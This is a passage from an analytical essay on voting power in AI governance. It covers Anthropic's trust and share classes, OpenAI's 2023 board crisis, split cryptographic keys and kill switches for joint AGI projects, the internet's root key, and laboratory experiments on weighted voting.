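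loops assumes that the casting vote applied only when the chief executive was a director and had no conflict of interest, so it would probably not have saved him in a vote on his own dismissal. On whether to release a model, though, it could have settled an even split.

The new rules could cause vacancies in another way. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval. If the trust and the approving party couldn't agree on a candidate, the board might again have three directors on each side. The trust would then depend on the board's rule for ties.

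Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a board committee whose members include Daniela Amodei. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Only four of the five positions were occupied when Anthropic listed:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
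- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

With four trustees, a majority is three. Each trustee's Banzhaf measure is 37.5%, the same as on a full trust of five, but the share of vote combinations that pass a decision falls from 50% to 31%. Any two of the four can block an appointment, compared with three on a full trust. If the trustees elect directors by the same majority rule, two of them could leave a board seat empty, and that deadlock could shift power on the board towards the founders.

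The trust's influence over AI models is indirect even when all its seats are filled. Popular AI reports that the trustees have no authority to run the company or set its strategy. Under the September charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could object through its directors but had no veto of its own over the transfer.

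### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's powers have changed a good deal since 2023. That year, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described an independent body of five members who had no financial interest in the company and could elect and remove some of its directors, and eventually a majority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had been the company's outside counsel, presented the arrangement as a novel attempt to help AI develop safely.

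Shareholders could overrule the trust, however. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists two ways to amend the trust's provisions before November 2025, though the wiki's own check only partly confirmed the entry. One required 75% of a specified set of votes, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. The other required majorities of founder and preferred stock. A group with more than a quarter of the relevant votes could block the first method, but this protected the trust only if someone could also block the second.

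By September 2026 the charter itself gave shareholders no way to override the trust. loops found that converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. The trust's founding agreement, which was still secret, might still have included a way to dissolve the trust. Anthropic filed that agreement publicly in October, along with the one governing the founders' company.

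The listing gave employees some voting power. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Overruling the trust is probably the most important use of the Class E shares, and it fits Popular AI's description of them as voting on specified protections. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

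On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders decide the general vote by themselves but need the employees to override the trust. If the founders and the employees each vote as a bloc, each bloc can veto an override and has a Banzhaf measure of 50%. A single founder, who sways the founders' company 31% of the time, has a measure of about 16%. The public and the trustees have a measure of zero.

It is unclear how much protection the employees provide. They have technical knowledge that outside investors lack, and they could refuse to help founders who wanted to abandon the company's mission. But the founders manage them, and many employees presumably own ordinary shares, which could lose value if the trust delayed a release. An employee who joins a competitor loses this voting stock. That rule keeps rivals from collecting votes, but it also removes the votes of people who leave for a competitor in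 protest.

### The case for the arrangement and against it

Anthropic mainly argues that ordinary shareholders would push it towards short-term profit at the expense of its mission. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, August 2026) reported that the founders' extra votes would help insulate them from such pressure. Anthropic has called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. The trust is supposed to add people who don't profit from the company's growth. The structure is also meant to last after the founders leave, when the trust will still choose most of the directors.

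Critics disagree about whose power is the problem. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its four trustees include experts in global health, economics and national security, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. On this view, the trust might use its majority to replace an incompetent executive and still fail to stop a dangerous training run.

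Others worry about directors who answer to no one with money at stake. Fortune (2026) reports that the law professor Jesse Fried compares such arrangements to the independent board that the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had while Unilever owned it. Its directors could pursue their social mission however much it cost Unilever, which couldn't easily remove them. Boycotts followed a dispute in 2021, and Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months, though the fall may have had other causes.

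Fried's criticism is weaker when the decision concerns a catastrophic risk. Someone who loses nothing if a product stays off the market may judge its dangers more fairly than someone who loses billions. But the founders' company and the trust both limit who can remove their members, and the people most exposed to an accident have no vote in either. If both made the same mistake about a model, the public shareholders could not correct it through the general vote, and someone outside the company would have to intervene.

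### OpenAI's board in 2023

A board can have the votes to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it. In November 2023, a six-member non-profit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Four of the members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, because they thought he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, both lost their board seats.

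On a board of six where four votes are enough, each member has a Banzhaf measure of 31%. Any four who always vote together control every decision, but they need all four votes if the other two members oppose them. Employees and investors have no vote, so their measure is zero.

Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. One of the four remaining directors, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, changed his mind and signed the employees' letter. The other three were still a majority, so the rules didn't force them to give in. Four days after the dismissal, Altman agreed to return (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

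The employees had power because they could make the board's victory worthless by leaving. In a more realistic model of the decision, the dismissal would last only if a majority of the board supported it and enough employees were willing to keep working. Treated as blocs, the board and the employees would each have a veto. Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave more believable by offering them jobs.

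A board may still be able to remove a popular chief executive. In this episode, the directors gave employees little explanation and had not secured the support of the largest investor, though Stokel-Walker notes that the events remain in dispute. A board that had prepared a successor and could explain a specific danger might have kept more of its staff. However, a board that expects to lose its employees may never put such a decision to a vote, and its voting records won't show that it held back.

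If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's rules would let the founders try to overrule the trust with the employees' support instead of relying on a threat to resign. This might avoid the chaos seen at OpenAI in November 2023, but it would also make it easier to defeat the people whose job is to restrain the founders.

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the equity, and Microsoft received about 27%. Although the Foundation's stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's, it appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Anthropic's trust appoints only four of that company's seven directors.

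The Foundation is less separate from the company than this suggests, because most of its directors also joined the company's board. When the Foundation reviews the company, these directors have to judge their own work. The power to appoint directors also doesn't solve the problem of 2023, because a foundation can replace an entire board much faster than it can replace hundreds of researchers.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

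Founders control several of Anthropic's competitors too, usually through shares with extra votes. Such structures have become common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each. In 2025 they gave him about 61% of the votes, though he owned about 13% of the stock, so he was a dictator in shareholder votes. Elon Musk similarly controls SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Neither company has a trust that appoints most of the board.

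Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares in its parent company, Alphabet. Together they had a little over half the votes in 2025, but neither had a majority alone. When they agree, the other shareholders cannot change the result. When they disagree, each needs votes from other shareholders to win, so ordinary investors can decide the result. If those investors are treated as one bloc, each of the three sides has a Banzhaf index of 33%. Anthropic's public shareholders would be in a similar position if their founders' company had two members.

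The founders' power at Meta and Alphabet shrinks if they sell or give away too many of their special shares. Anthropic's Class F share removes this limit but has others that compensate. Four founders must normally agree, the general vote elects only three directors, and the share lapses when too few founders remain.

The New York Times Company is a closer precedent for Anthropic's trust. Members of the family that has long controlled the newspaper elect most of the company's directors through a separate class of shares, and ordinary shareholders elect the rest. This arrangement is also meant to protect a mission from the stock market. But the family would lose money if the newspaper failed, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company.

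### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI within a framework set by a host government, and that people and institutions around the world be able to buy shares in them. He compares this with a secret national programme and with joint projects modelled on CERN or Intelsat.

Shared ownership needs few new institutions, because companies, stock exchanges and property law already exist, whereas a treaty on joint control could take years to negotiate. Foreign governments and savers who held shares would also have a reason to want the leading project to succeed instead of racing against it, since they would be entitled to part of the profits. They could sell their shares if they lost confidence.

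Owning shares doesn't necessarily give a shareholder influence. Suppose a company has 1,000 shareholders with one share and one vote each, and a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. Each shareholder has a Banzhaf measure of 2.5%. Now suppose one investor buys 100 of these shares, leaving 900 small holders.

| | Large holder (100 votes) | Each small holder (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure | 99.9% | 0.01% |
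| Shapley-Shubik index | 11% | 0.1% |

The two indices differ for the same reason as in the earlier example of one large voter among 300 small ones. If shareholders vote by coin toss, the purchase cuts each remaining small holder's chance of deciding the outcome by a factor of about 250, even though they all keep their votes. Real shareholders fall between the two indices' assumptions, since they read the same news but don't all react the same way.

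Capping each investor at ten votes would help the small holders. The large holder's Banzhaf measure would fall to 26%, and each small holder's would return to 2.5%. But the company would have to identify accounts under common control, because an investor with 100 votes could otherwise keep them all by splitting its shares among ten names.

Investment funds create the same concentration without a takeover. If a fund buys the 100 shares on behalf of thousands of savers, its managers have the power in the table's first column. The savers get the profits but can't decide how to vote unless the fund lets them. Ownership could therefore spread widely across countries while a few fund managers in New York or London did most of the voting.

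None of these reforms would help small shareholders at a company where the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic's listing let the public invest in frontier AI, as Bostrom's proposal requires, but it shared profits much more widely than control. Wide investment would produce shared control only if the shares carried effective votes and shareholders could vote on decisions that directors normally make, such as whether to release a model.

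Even one vote per share would leave out people with no savings to invest. A government could buy shares for its citizens, but then the government would hold the vote. If the host government seized the company or ordered it to release or withhold a model, foreign shareholders might be able to sue for compensation but could not stop the government by voting. Bostrom's proposal is better suited to sharing the wealth from AGI than to giving the public a veto over its development.

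## Split keys and shared shutdown controls

A host government willing to override shareholders can also ignore a lost vote in an international body, so some proposals build joint control into the technology itself. In these proposals, several parties each hold either part of a cryptographic key or a switch that can stop a data centre. How far this restrains a powerful member depends on which steps need a key and who has the hardware.

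### How to split a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. This takes 462 padlocks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. A cabinet that any six of nine countries could open would need 126 padlocks and 56 keys per country. Shamir's solution uses points on a curve instead of locks.

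The simplest case uses a straight line, because two points determine a line and one point does not. Suppose A, B and C want any two of them to be able to recover the secret number 6. A trusted dealer picks a random slope, here 4, and calculates the height of the line 6 + 4x at x = 1, 2 and 3. The dealer then subtracts 11 from any result of 11 or more, repeating until it is below 11.

| Holder | Calculation | Piece |
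|---|---|---|
| A | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 + 8 = 14 | 3 |
| C | 6 + 12 = 18 | 7 |

If A and B compare their pieces, they see that one step along the line goes from 10 to 3. The slope must be 4, since 10 + 4 = 14, which becomes 3. They can then find the secret by going one step back from A's piece, which gives 10 − 4 = 6.

A alone knows only the number 10. A would have received the same number if the secret were 0 and the slope 10, or if the secret were 1 and the slope 9, and so on through all eleven possible secrets. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, A's piece makes none of these secrets more likely than the others.

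For a threshold of six, the dealer uses a curve with five random coefficients:

q(x) = D + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + a<sub>3</sub>x<sup>3</sup> + a<sub>4</sub>x<sup>4</sup> + a<sub>5</sub>x<sup>5</sup>

The secret is D, and the nine holders receive the points q(1) to q(9). Any six points determine the curve q and therefore D, but with only five, every value of D is equally likely. Each holder's piece is about as long as the secret, so a project would encrypt its model weights with a short key and split only the key.

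Raising the threshold makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. If five of nine pieces are enough, the holders can lose four and still recover the key, and a thief with four learns nothing. At a threshold of six, a thief needs six pieces instead of five, but the holders can lose only three.

### Key-holders as voters

A group of holders either has enough pieces to recover the secret or doesn't, and adding holders never stops a group from recovering it. Hameed and Slinko (2013), in *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes*, therefore treat the groups that can recover the secret as the winning coalitions of a simple voting game, so all the usual measures of power apply.

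Unlike a vote, a piece of a split key works as well for a thief as for its owner, so a winning coalition may include someone who was never admitted under any treaty.

Shamir also showed how to give holders unequal weight by handing some of them several pieces. In his example, a company's president has three pieces, each vice-president has two and each executive has one, and signing a cheque takes three. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes a vault with a threshold of five. The owner's code has a weight of five, the three managers' codes have a weight of three each, and the three shift leaders' codes have a weight of one each.

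| | Weight | Banzhaf measure | Power to block | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 5 | 31% | 19% | 100% |
| Each manager | 3 | 19% | 11% | 60% |
| Each shift leader | 1 | 9% | 6% | 30% |

The owner can always open the vault but can rarely keep it shut, because two managers can open it without the owner. If the vault held a dangerous AI model, the power to keep it shut would matter more than the power to open it.

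### How rounding removes small holders

Key pieces can't be divided, so a scheme with unequal weights has to convert them into whole numbers of pieces. As in the earlier example of weights rounded to the nearest ten, this can leave a small party with no power. Suppose three parties have 48%, 48% and 4% of the votes, which gives them equal power under majority rule. If they receive five, five and none of ten pieces, and unlocking takes six, the third party loses its power and each of the others gains a veto.

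Blockchains, whose users jointly maintain a record, face this problem on a large scale because they often weight users by how much money they have committed. *Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) gives a method for converting such weights into a small number of "tickets", each good for one piece of the secret. In one version, any group with less than a third of the weight receives less than half the tickets, which keeps a dishonest group of that size from unlocking the secret.

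Tonkikh and Freitas tested this version on real distributions of funds. On the Aptos blockchain, it gave out 27 tickets among 104 parties, so at least 77 parties got none. On Algorand, it gave out 293 tickets among 42,920 parties, so more than 99% got none. The method protects the system from attack, as intended, but it doesn't protect small holders' influence. They acknowledge that it doesn't preserve fairness.

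They also offer a partial remedy in which everyone votes with their full weight, and ticket holders release their pieces only after enough weight has voted yes. This restores the small holders' influence as long as the ticket holders follow the procedure. The cryptography does not enforce the vote, so holders with enough tickets could skip it and still gain access.

Some schemes avoid rounding to a few tickets but leave it uncertain whether some groups can recover the secret. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) uses one threshold above which a group can recover the secret and a lower one below which it learns nothing. It guarantees neither outcome for groups between the two. If the thresholds were 60% and 67%, a treaty could not rely on the scheme either to admit or to exclude an alliance with 63% of the weight.

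### Votes, keys and switches in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan avoids weighted keys by treating its nine founding members equally. Each would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the members (six) would have to agree to decrypt them. The original Intelsat shared all its technical information with its members. In a discussion of the plan, Forethought suggests that an AGI project could share less by distributing only encrypted chunks of the weights.

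The United States has no veto over decryption, since any six of its eight partners together hold enough pieces of the key. Each founding member has a Banzhaf measure of 22% and could block 43% of the successful combinations. A country that bought all 23% of the equity for sale would hold no piece of the key.

The plan also gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the project's data centres. It doesn't specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, the switches would work like Coleman's fire alarm, which anyone can set off, and operation would continue only while none of the nine leaders uses a switch. The table combines these controls with the draft treaty's voting rules for the period when only the founding members can vote.

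| Step | What it takes | United States | Each other founding member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | More than half the votes | Dictator | Powerless |
| Approve deployment | Two-thirds of the votes | Dictator | Powerless |
| Decrypt the model weights | Any six of nine | Equal, no veto | Equal, no veto |
| Keep the data centres running | All nine | Veto | Veto |
| Shut them down | Any one of nine | Can act alone | Can act alone |

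The United States is thus a dictator under the formal rules but an ordinary key-holder for the vault. Its allies cannot start anything themselves, but they hold eight vetoes, any one of which can stop the model once it is running.

When a step has to pass two of these controls, the combined rule can be more balanced than either alone. If deployment needs both the American-controlled vote and six pieces of the key, it needs the United States and any five others. The draft treaty omits this condition for major decisions. It also omits the divided weights and the kill switches, so allies who signed it as written would have none of these protections.

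The two controls balance each other only if nobody can bypass the vote. Six allies with the encrypted file could decrypt it against American wishes, and up to half of the project's computing power would be on their territory. A designer could prevent this by splitting the key into two halves, both needed for decryption. The United States would hold one half, and the other would be divided among the eight allies so that any five could recover that half. Hameed and Slinko call this kind of scheme a composition, in which a group takes the place of one participant.

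A switch that one country can use alone could be used by mistake or as a threat. If each of the nine countries had a 2% chance per year of shutting the project down without good reason, independently of the others, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year would be 17%. If a shutdown required two countries to act together, the chance would be about 1.3%. A small member could also threaten to stop the data centres to get its way on the budget, although a shutdown would end its own access to the model too.

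What happens after a shutdown matters as much as the number of switches. If stopping the machines erases the decrypted copy from their memory, restarting them takes six pieces of the key. One country could then cause a pause but would need three others to prolong it. That seems reasonable for an emergency, since one government can react quickly but can't hold up the project indefinitely.

Forethought intends the switches as a defence against the United States taking over the data centres after it creates AGI. It concedes that the United States might refuse them and mentions a milder version, in which each founding member owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the eight allies owned half of the chips in equal shares, each could remove about 6% of the computing power. Together they could remove half, and the United States could keep running the rest.

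In April 2026, President Trump endorsed a kill switch for AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster*. But a switch that only one government controls gives other countries no protection from that government.

### The internet's root key

The best-documented example of shared key control protects the internet's address system, which translates names such as website addresses into numbers. A master key called the root key lets computers check that the answers they receive are genuine. An affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, operates the key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

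IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers at each site, all from outside the organisation, to activate the key. Seven other people hold pieces of a separate key that protects the backups, and five of them must cooperate to recover that key. Each person has the same Banzhaf measure under both rules, but it takes five officers to block activation and only three backup key holders to block recovery.

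| | Activation: three of seven | Recovery: five of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Each holder's Banzhaf measure | 23% | 23% |
| Power to block | 15% | 52% |
| Power to initiate | 52% | 15% |
| Fewest holders who can block | Five | Three |

Activation is routine, so the rule makes it fairly easy to find enough officers. The higher threshold makes sense for recovery because it would rarely be necessary and a thief who could rebuild the backup key would be dangerous.

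IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 current holders under 17 countries, with only three under the United States. It bars anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. About four times a year, some of the officers meet in a ceremony to approve other keys with the root key, while the public watches online.

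Two events in 2020 tested this arrangement. In February, the lock on a safe failed the day before a ceremony. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling it open, and the ceremony took place four days late (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*). Staff had earlier drilled open the deposit boxes of two officers who resigned.

Then the pandemic prevented the officers from travelling. Four of the seven sent their credentials to four ICANN staff members in the Los Angeles area, and staff carried out the April ceremony while the officers watched by video and could object. They approved nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the staff members received the credentials independently and that only seven people were in the facility.

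For that ceremony, one organisation's staff had more than the three credentials they needed. The officers consented, ICANN's board approved the change and anyone could watch, so the staff did not seize control. Even so, the formal threshold of three independent officers held only while the officers could reach the building. Davies also notes that ICANN designed the facilities to work in a disaster without the minimum number of officers.

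The system's main defence is detection. Davies explains that its designers worry most about someone using the key unnoticed, because they can replace the key if they detect a break-in. Replacement is practical, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 October 2026 as the date of the latest change. An AI project has no equivalent remedy if someone copies its model weights, because a new key protects the original file but not the copy.

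### Nine keys, one organisation

A 2022 theft from Ronin, a blockchain network for an online game, shows what can happen when keys look more independent than they are. Nine keys guarded the network's funds, and any five could approve a withdrawal. The game's developer controlled four of them and had permission to sign with a fifth. Attackers who broke into its systems gained all five and took cryptocurrency worth roughly $600 million.

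If nine separate organisations each hold one key, each has a Banzhaf measure of 27%. If one organisation controls four keys, its measure is 94% and each of the other five has 6%. With five keys it is a dictator, and so is anyone who takes over its systems. Extra keys make theft harder only if the thief has to break into more organisations to get them.

Intelsat for AGI could have the same weakness. Five of its nine founding members already share intelligence. If they stored their pieces on the same system, a thief who broke into it would be one piece short of the six needed to decrypt the model weights. All nine could lose their pieces at once if they bought their secure storage from the same supplier. A treaty could require separate storage and suppliers, much as IANA requires its key-holders to come from separate organisations. IANA also has its recovery holders prove every year that they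 still have their pieces.

### Two keys for one missile

From 1958, the United States placed 60 Thor nuclear missiles in Britain. British crews operated the missiles and American personnel looked after the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. The US Strategic Air Command kept control of the warheads after the first squadron passed to the Royal Air Force, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. A launch needed both a British and an American key.

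Each government had a Banzhaf measure of 50% and a full veto, but could not launch alone. This was stronger than a treaty promise because each side physically controlled something the other needed. Twigg and Scott (2000) found that the missiles were at a high state of readiness during the Cuban missile crisis, so shared control did not slow them down much.

But Britain's veto covered only those 60 missiles. The United States had many other nuclear weapons it could use without British consent. Similarly, an ally's veto over a joint AI project would not cover American data centres outside that project.

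In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy permissive links, which keep a weapon from working without authorisation, for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to non-American forces. The links gave the United States a veto over the use of these weapons that did not depend entirely on American guards standing next to them.

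### What a key cannot do

Encryption protects a model's weights only until a data centre decrypts them to run the model. From then on, the machines contain a usable copy. Shamir's scheme lets the holders replace all their pieces without changing the secret, which makes any pieces a thief collected earlier useless. Replacing the pieces can't remove a copy of the weights that someone has already decrypted.

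This limits the protection in the situation Forethought fears most. If the United States seized the project after AGI was created, the model would probably already be running, half of it on American soil. The allies could refuse to help with any further decryption, but that would not stop the machines. They would have to rely on the kill switches, which are inside the data centres. A government that controlled a site would also control its guards, staff and power supply, so a switch there may only give the allies a short time to act.

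The root key has the same limit. IANA's policy requires all the equipment for using the key to be inside the operator's own two facilities, both in the United States. The 14 officers who can activate the key come from 13 countries, but none of them could use it if the operator refused them entry.

Splitting a key doesn't force its holders to cooperate either. If four founding members of Intelsat for AGI lost or destroyed their pieces, the other five could never decrypt the file. Losing a model this way might be tolerable, because the project could train another, but losing a safety system that the members needed in an emergency would be much worse.

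### Chips under joint control

Researchers have proposed building the controls into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes mechanisms called flexHEGs that would check what a chip is doing and enforce agreed rules without revealing the owner's secrets. The chip would act as a trusted third party between states, because no existing organisation has the trust of all the major powers.

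States would also have to trust the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers several ways to build that trust, including joint inspection of an existing design, collaboration on a new one, and redundant or adversarial designs. If every chip contained one American and one Chinese security module and ran large training jobs only when both approved, it would act as a dual key, giving each country a veto. If a third country added a module and any two could decide, no state could start or stop the work alone.

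Someone must also be able to change the rules. In the same work, states are expected to monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds, including those that determine which chips count as relevant to AI. Whoever can update the chips' instructions could therefore have more power than whoever votes on a single training run, so approving an update should require at least as high a threshold as approving a run.

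Chip controls could require repeated consent to keep a model running. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal for chips that run frontier models only under a continuous licence. If six of nine countries had to renew the licence every month, any four could stop the model by doing nothing. Stopping it this way would be harder than if one country could press a switch alone, but easier than winning a vote to shut it down. The drawback is that a failed meeting would stop the model just as a deliberate refusal would.

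The parties might also want to stop training while letting people use existing models. One option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is to make chips that run models efficiently but are poor at training them. Today's specialised chips may not be bad enough at training for this to work, so manufacturers would need new designs.

Such a system would not cover older chips. Scher and colleagues propose moving every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips into monitored facilities. Domestic authorities would find the chips, and international inspectors would check that they had done so honestly. Inspectors could see whether a government was keeping to the agreement, but the chips would still be on its territory.

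Other countries have some influence over such a government if they control its supply of chips. Under the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that failed to meet international safeguards. This works best against a country that still needs new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a member that later breaks the agreement. Such a member could stockpile chips before leaving.

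*The Open-Weight Paradox* says adoption is a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility. It argues that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to several national ones, and suggests subsidised trials in public services such as health systems. Those incentives may persuade chipmakers and the countries that buy from them, but they offer much less to a government with the most computing power, which would be giving other countries a veto over machines it now controls alone.

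## Laboratory experiments on weighted voting

The value of a veto or a large block of votes depends partly on how people use it. Economists have studied this by paying students to bargain under weighted voting rules. Their experiments broadly support the theory that bargaining position matters more than the number of votes, but beginners often confuse the two.

### Rival predictions for one game

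Suppose three players must divide 120 points, which they can later exchange for cash. One strong player has three votes, two weak players have two each, and a proposal needs five votes. The strong player has a veto but needs one weak player's support to pass a proposal. The winning coalitions are the same as in the oversight body described earlier, which had votes of 50, 49 and 1 and a threshold of 51.

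In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition partners divide their gains in proportion to the votes each brings, which is now known as Gamson's law. Under this rule, the strong player would take 72 points for bringing three of the coalition's five votes, leaving 48 for its partner. If it chose each weak player as its partner half the time, each would average 24 points. The Banzhaf index happens to give the same 72 and 24, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives the strong player 80 points and each weak player 20.

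A third prediction comes from a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. One player is picked at random to propose a division, and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, a proposer is again picked at random. Players who care only about money accept any offer at least as good as what they expect from another round.

With a limit of 20 rounds, the game can be solved backward from the last round. In that round the proposer can take everything, so each player expects 40 points on average. In round 19, a proposer therefore offers one partner 40 points and keeps 80. A weak proposer must choose the strong player, but a strong proposer can choose either weak player. At the start of round 19, the strong player therefore expects about 53 points and each weak player about 33. One round earlier the figures are 65 and 28, and the gap grows with each earlier round. At the start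 of round one, the strong player expects 118 points and each weak player one.

| | Strong player | Each weak player |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to votes | 51 | 34 |
| Gamson's law | 72 | 24 |
| Banzhaf index | 72 | 24 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 80 | 20 |
| Baron-Ferejohn model | 118 | 1 |
| Actual result, free bargaining | 91 | 14 |
| Actual result, Baron-Ferejohn rules | 79 | 21 |

Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) report the free-bargaining result in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*. They recruited 160 students at the University of Nottingham, who played this game or one of two variants for ten rounds with changing partners. Anyone could make or support a proposal at any time, and the first proposal to get enough votes took effect. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009) report the other result in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*. They had 160 students play the same games under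 Baron and Ferejohn's rules. The table shows average earnings in the last four rounds.

The students bargained harder as the rounds went on. In the first round of each experiment, 17 of the 48 groups split the points equally among all their members, but only two did in the last. Under free bargaining, the strong player's average share from a two-player coalition rose from 77 points to 98.

These results help with the open question of whether B and C in the oversight body could resist undercutting each other. The weak players did undercut each other, but never to the point of accepting almost nothing. The strong player earned less under the Baron-Ferejohn rules than under free bargaining, although the model predicts that it will get nearly everything. Drouvelis and colleagues conclude that power depends on how the agenda works as well as on votes and thresholds.

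### What a new member changes

Both experiments also tested Brams and Affuso's paradox of new members, which earlier calculations had found for Luxembourg. In one variant, the same three players needed only four votes, so any two could win. In the other, a fourth player with one vote joined, and the threshold was five votes. The strong player could then win with either weak player, and the two weak players could win together if the newcomer joined them.

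| | Proportional to votes | Shapley-Shubik index | Baron-Ferejohn model | Free bargaining | Baron-Ferejohn rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three players, four votes needed** | | | | | |
| Strong player | 51 | 40 | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Each weak player | 34 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| **Four players, five votes needed** | | | | | |
| Strong player | 45 | 50 | 45 | 69 | 51 |
| Each weak player | 30 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 31 |
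| Newcomer | 15 | 10 | 15 | 1 | 8 |

The newcomer's arrival helped the weak players when it ended the strong player's veto. Compared with the three-player game that needed five votes, their average earnings rose from 14 to 25 points under free bargaining and from 21 to 31 under the Baron-Ferejohn rules.

It also helped the strong player compared with the three-player game that needed four votes, even though the strong player had no use for the newcomer's vote. Under the Baron-Ferejohn rules, this was mainly because the strong player joined 85% of minimal winning coalitions instead of 63%. Under free bargaining, it also received a larger share within those coalitions. The nucleolus predicts no gain for the strong player, so this result fits the standard power indices better.

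The indices predicted the direction of these changes better than their size. The Shapley-Shubik index came within three points of every average under the Baron-Ferejohn rules, but it was 19 points too low for the strong player in the four-player game under free bargaining. The newcomer earned almost nothing in that case because the two weak players rarely joined it. A coalition without the strong player formed in only one of the last 64 games.

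Part of the explanation may be that three people are harder to bring together than two. Guerci, Hanaki and colleagues (2014) tested this in *A methodological note on a weighted voting experiment*, with 256 participants in France and Japan who divided 100 points. In one game, the players had 8, 6, 4 and 4 votes and needed 14 to win. The two largest players could win together, but either one needed both small players to win without the other. The researchers varied whether players kept the same role and whether they could support several proposals at once.

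Minimal coalitions of three formed in 15 of the last 80 games when roles changed and players could support several proposals, and in 29 when players kept their roles and could support only one proposal at a time. Negotiations also took longer under the stricter procedure. In the four-player game from Nottingham, however, coalitions of two remained far more common than coalitions of three even under that procedure.

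In *Power and preferences*, Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009) confirmed the basic Nottingham findings with new data. They then gave players preferences about whom to join in a coalition, and even small changes in these preferences significantly changed players' shares.

### More votes with the same bargaining position

The clearest test of Gamson's law is to change how many votes each player holds without changing which coalitions can win. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, did this with 108 undergraduates at Ohio State University, 57 of whom returned for a second session. Groups of three divided $30 by simple majority under the Baron-Ferejohn rules, this time with no limit on rounds.

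In some groups each of the three players had 33 votes, and in others the players had 45, 45 and 9. In both cases any two players could win together, so the standard indices give each player a third of the power. By Gamson's law, a player with 45 votes should always choose the player with 9 votes as a partner and take 45/54 of the money, or 83%. In the Baron-Ferejohn model, any proposer should keep two-thirds and offer one partner a third, however many votes each player has.

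Both predictions got the amounts wrong, but Gamson's law was much further off. When everyone had the same chance to propose, inexperienced proposers with 45 votes asked for 53% of the money and those with nine asked for 48%. Among returning players, the figures were 53% and 52%. Proposers kept less than the two-thirds the model predicted because their partners often rejected modest offers and nearly always rejected offers below a third.

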